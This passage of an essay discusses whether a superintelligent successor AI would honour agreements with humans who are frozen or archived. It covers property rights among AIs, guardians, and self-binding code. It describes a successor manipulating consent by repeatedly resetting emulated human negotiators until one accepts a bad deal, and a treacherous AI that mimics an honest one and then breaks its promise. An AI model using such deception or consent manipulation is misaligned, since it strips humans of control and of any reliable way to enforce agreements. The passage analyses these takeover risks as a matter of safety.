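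A single promise of peace is weaker than repeated trade. *Beyond Control*, a forum post that explains Salib and Goldstein's argument, points out that an AI would have good reason to doubt that humans would keep a costly promise when they could attack first. Humans would have the same reason to doubt a successor, especially once it was stronger than they were.

Other AIs might give an AI reason to keep its agreements with humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, even though they could change the law and easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason is that taking everything from one group would destroy everyone else's trust in property rights. In an economy of many AIs, robbing humans might similarly make each AI wonder whether it would be next. But if AIs can inspect each other's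 minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they could trust each other without extending that trust to humans.

In principle, people in storage could still own things. Some people who plan to have their bodies frozen have set up trusts to manage their money until someone revives them. A successor could archive everyone and hold the Earth in trust for them, and other AIs might accept that it had respected human property. But a successor that archived people to get their land and atoms would be unlikely to leave the Earth untouched.

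Storage makes an agreement harder to amend, monitor and enforce. For example, humans might agree to give up control and go into storage in return for the successor's promise to revive them on a restored Earth after a thousand years. They could consent to this beforehand, but if the successor later wanted to extend the term to ten thousand years, there would be nobody to ask. No one in storage would notice when the thousand years were up or be able to check that their files were intact. If the successor broke its promise, they couldn't complain or stop cooperating.

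Running emulations could respond to proposals, but the successor could cheat by resetting them. Suppose an emulated negotiator has a 1% chance of accepting any particular pitch for a bad deal. The successor could reset the negotiator after each refusal and try a different pitch. After 300 attempts, there would be a 95% chance that the negotiator had accepted at least once. It would remember only the successful pitch, and its agreement would be very weak evidence that the deal was good.

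A guardian could solve some of these problems. Courts appoint guardians for patients in comas, who can't agree to treatment or object to it, and these guardians are useful because they don't answer to the hospital. Stored humans would need someone outside the successor's control, such as a rival AI or a group of people who had stayed awake. The group could be much smaller than humanity, so an agreement might be enforceable even if most people were in storage. But the guardians would need some way to penalize the successor for a breach, and a few thousand people who relied on the successor for air wouldn't have one.

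Living people may not be able to enforce an agreement with a superintelligence either. Soares argues that an AI has a reason to keep a promise to humans only if they could tell beforehand whether it would keep it, and would have refused the deal if not. If an honest AI and a treacherous one look the same, the treacherous one gets the same deal and then breaks it. The AI could change its own code to bind itself, as Matolcsi's test requires. If it did so reliably, stored people would be as safe as living ones. But somebody would have to check the code before everyone went into storage, and Soares thinks that anyone able to check it could probably have built a friendly AI.

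If the successor does keep its word, whether its promise protects living people depends on the wording. A vault of brain scans would fulfil a promise to preserve humanity's memory and might fulfil a vague promise to "preserve humanity", but it couldn't fulfil a promise that people would go on living and raising children on Earth. Aliens and simulated tests likewise give a successor a reason to keep people alive only if an archive wouldn't satisfy them. Humans can't choose what aliens want, but they can write the terms of their own agreements and tests, and they would be wise to say explicitly that storage doesn't count as preserving humanity.
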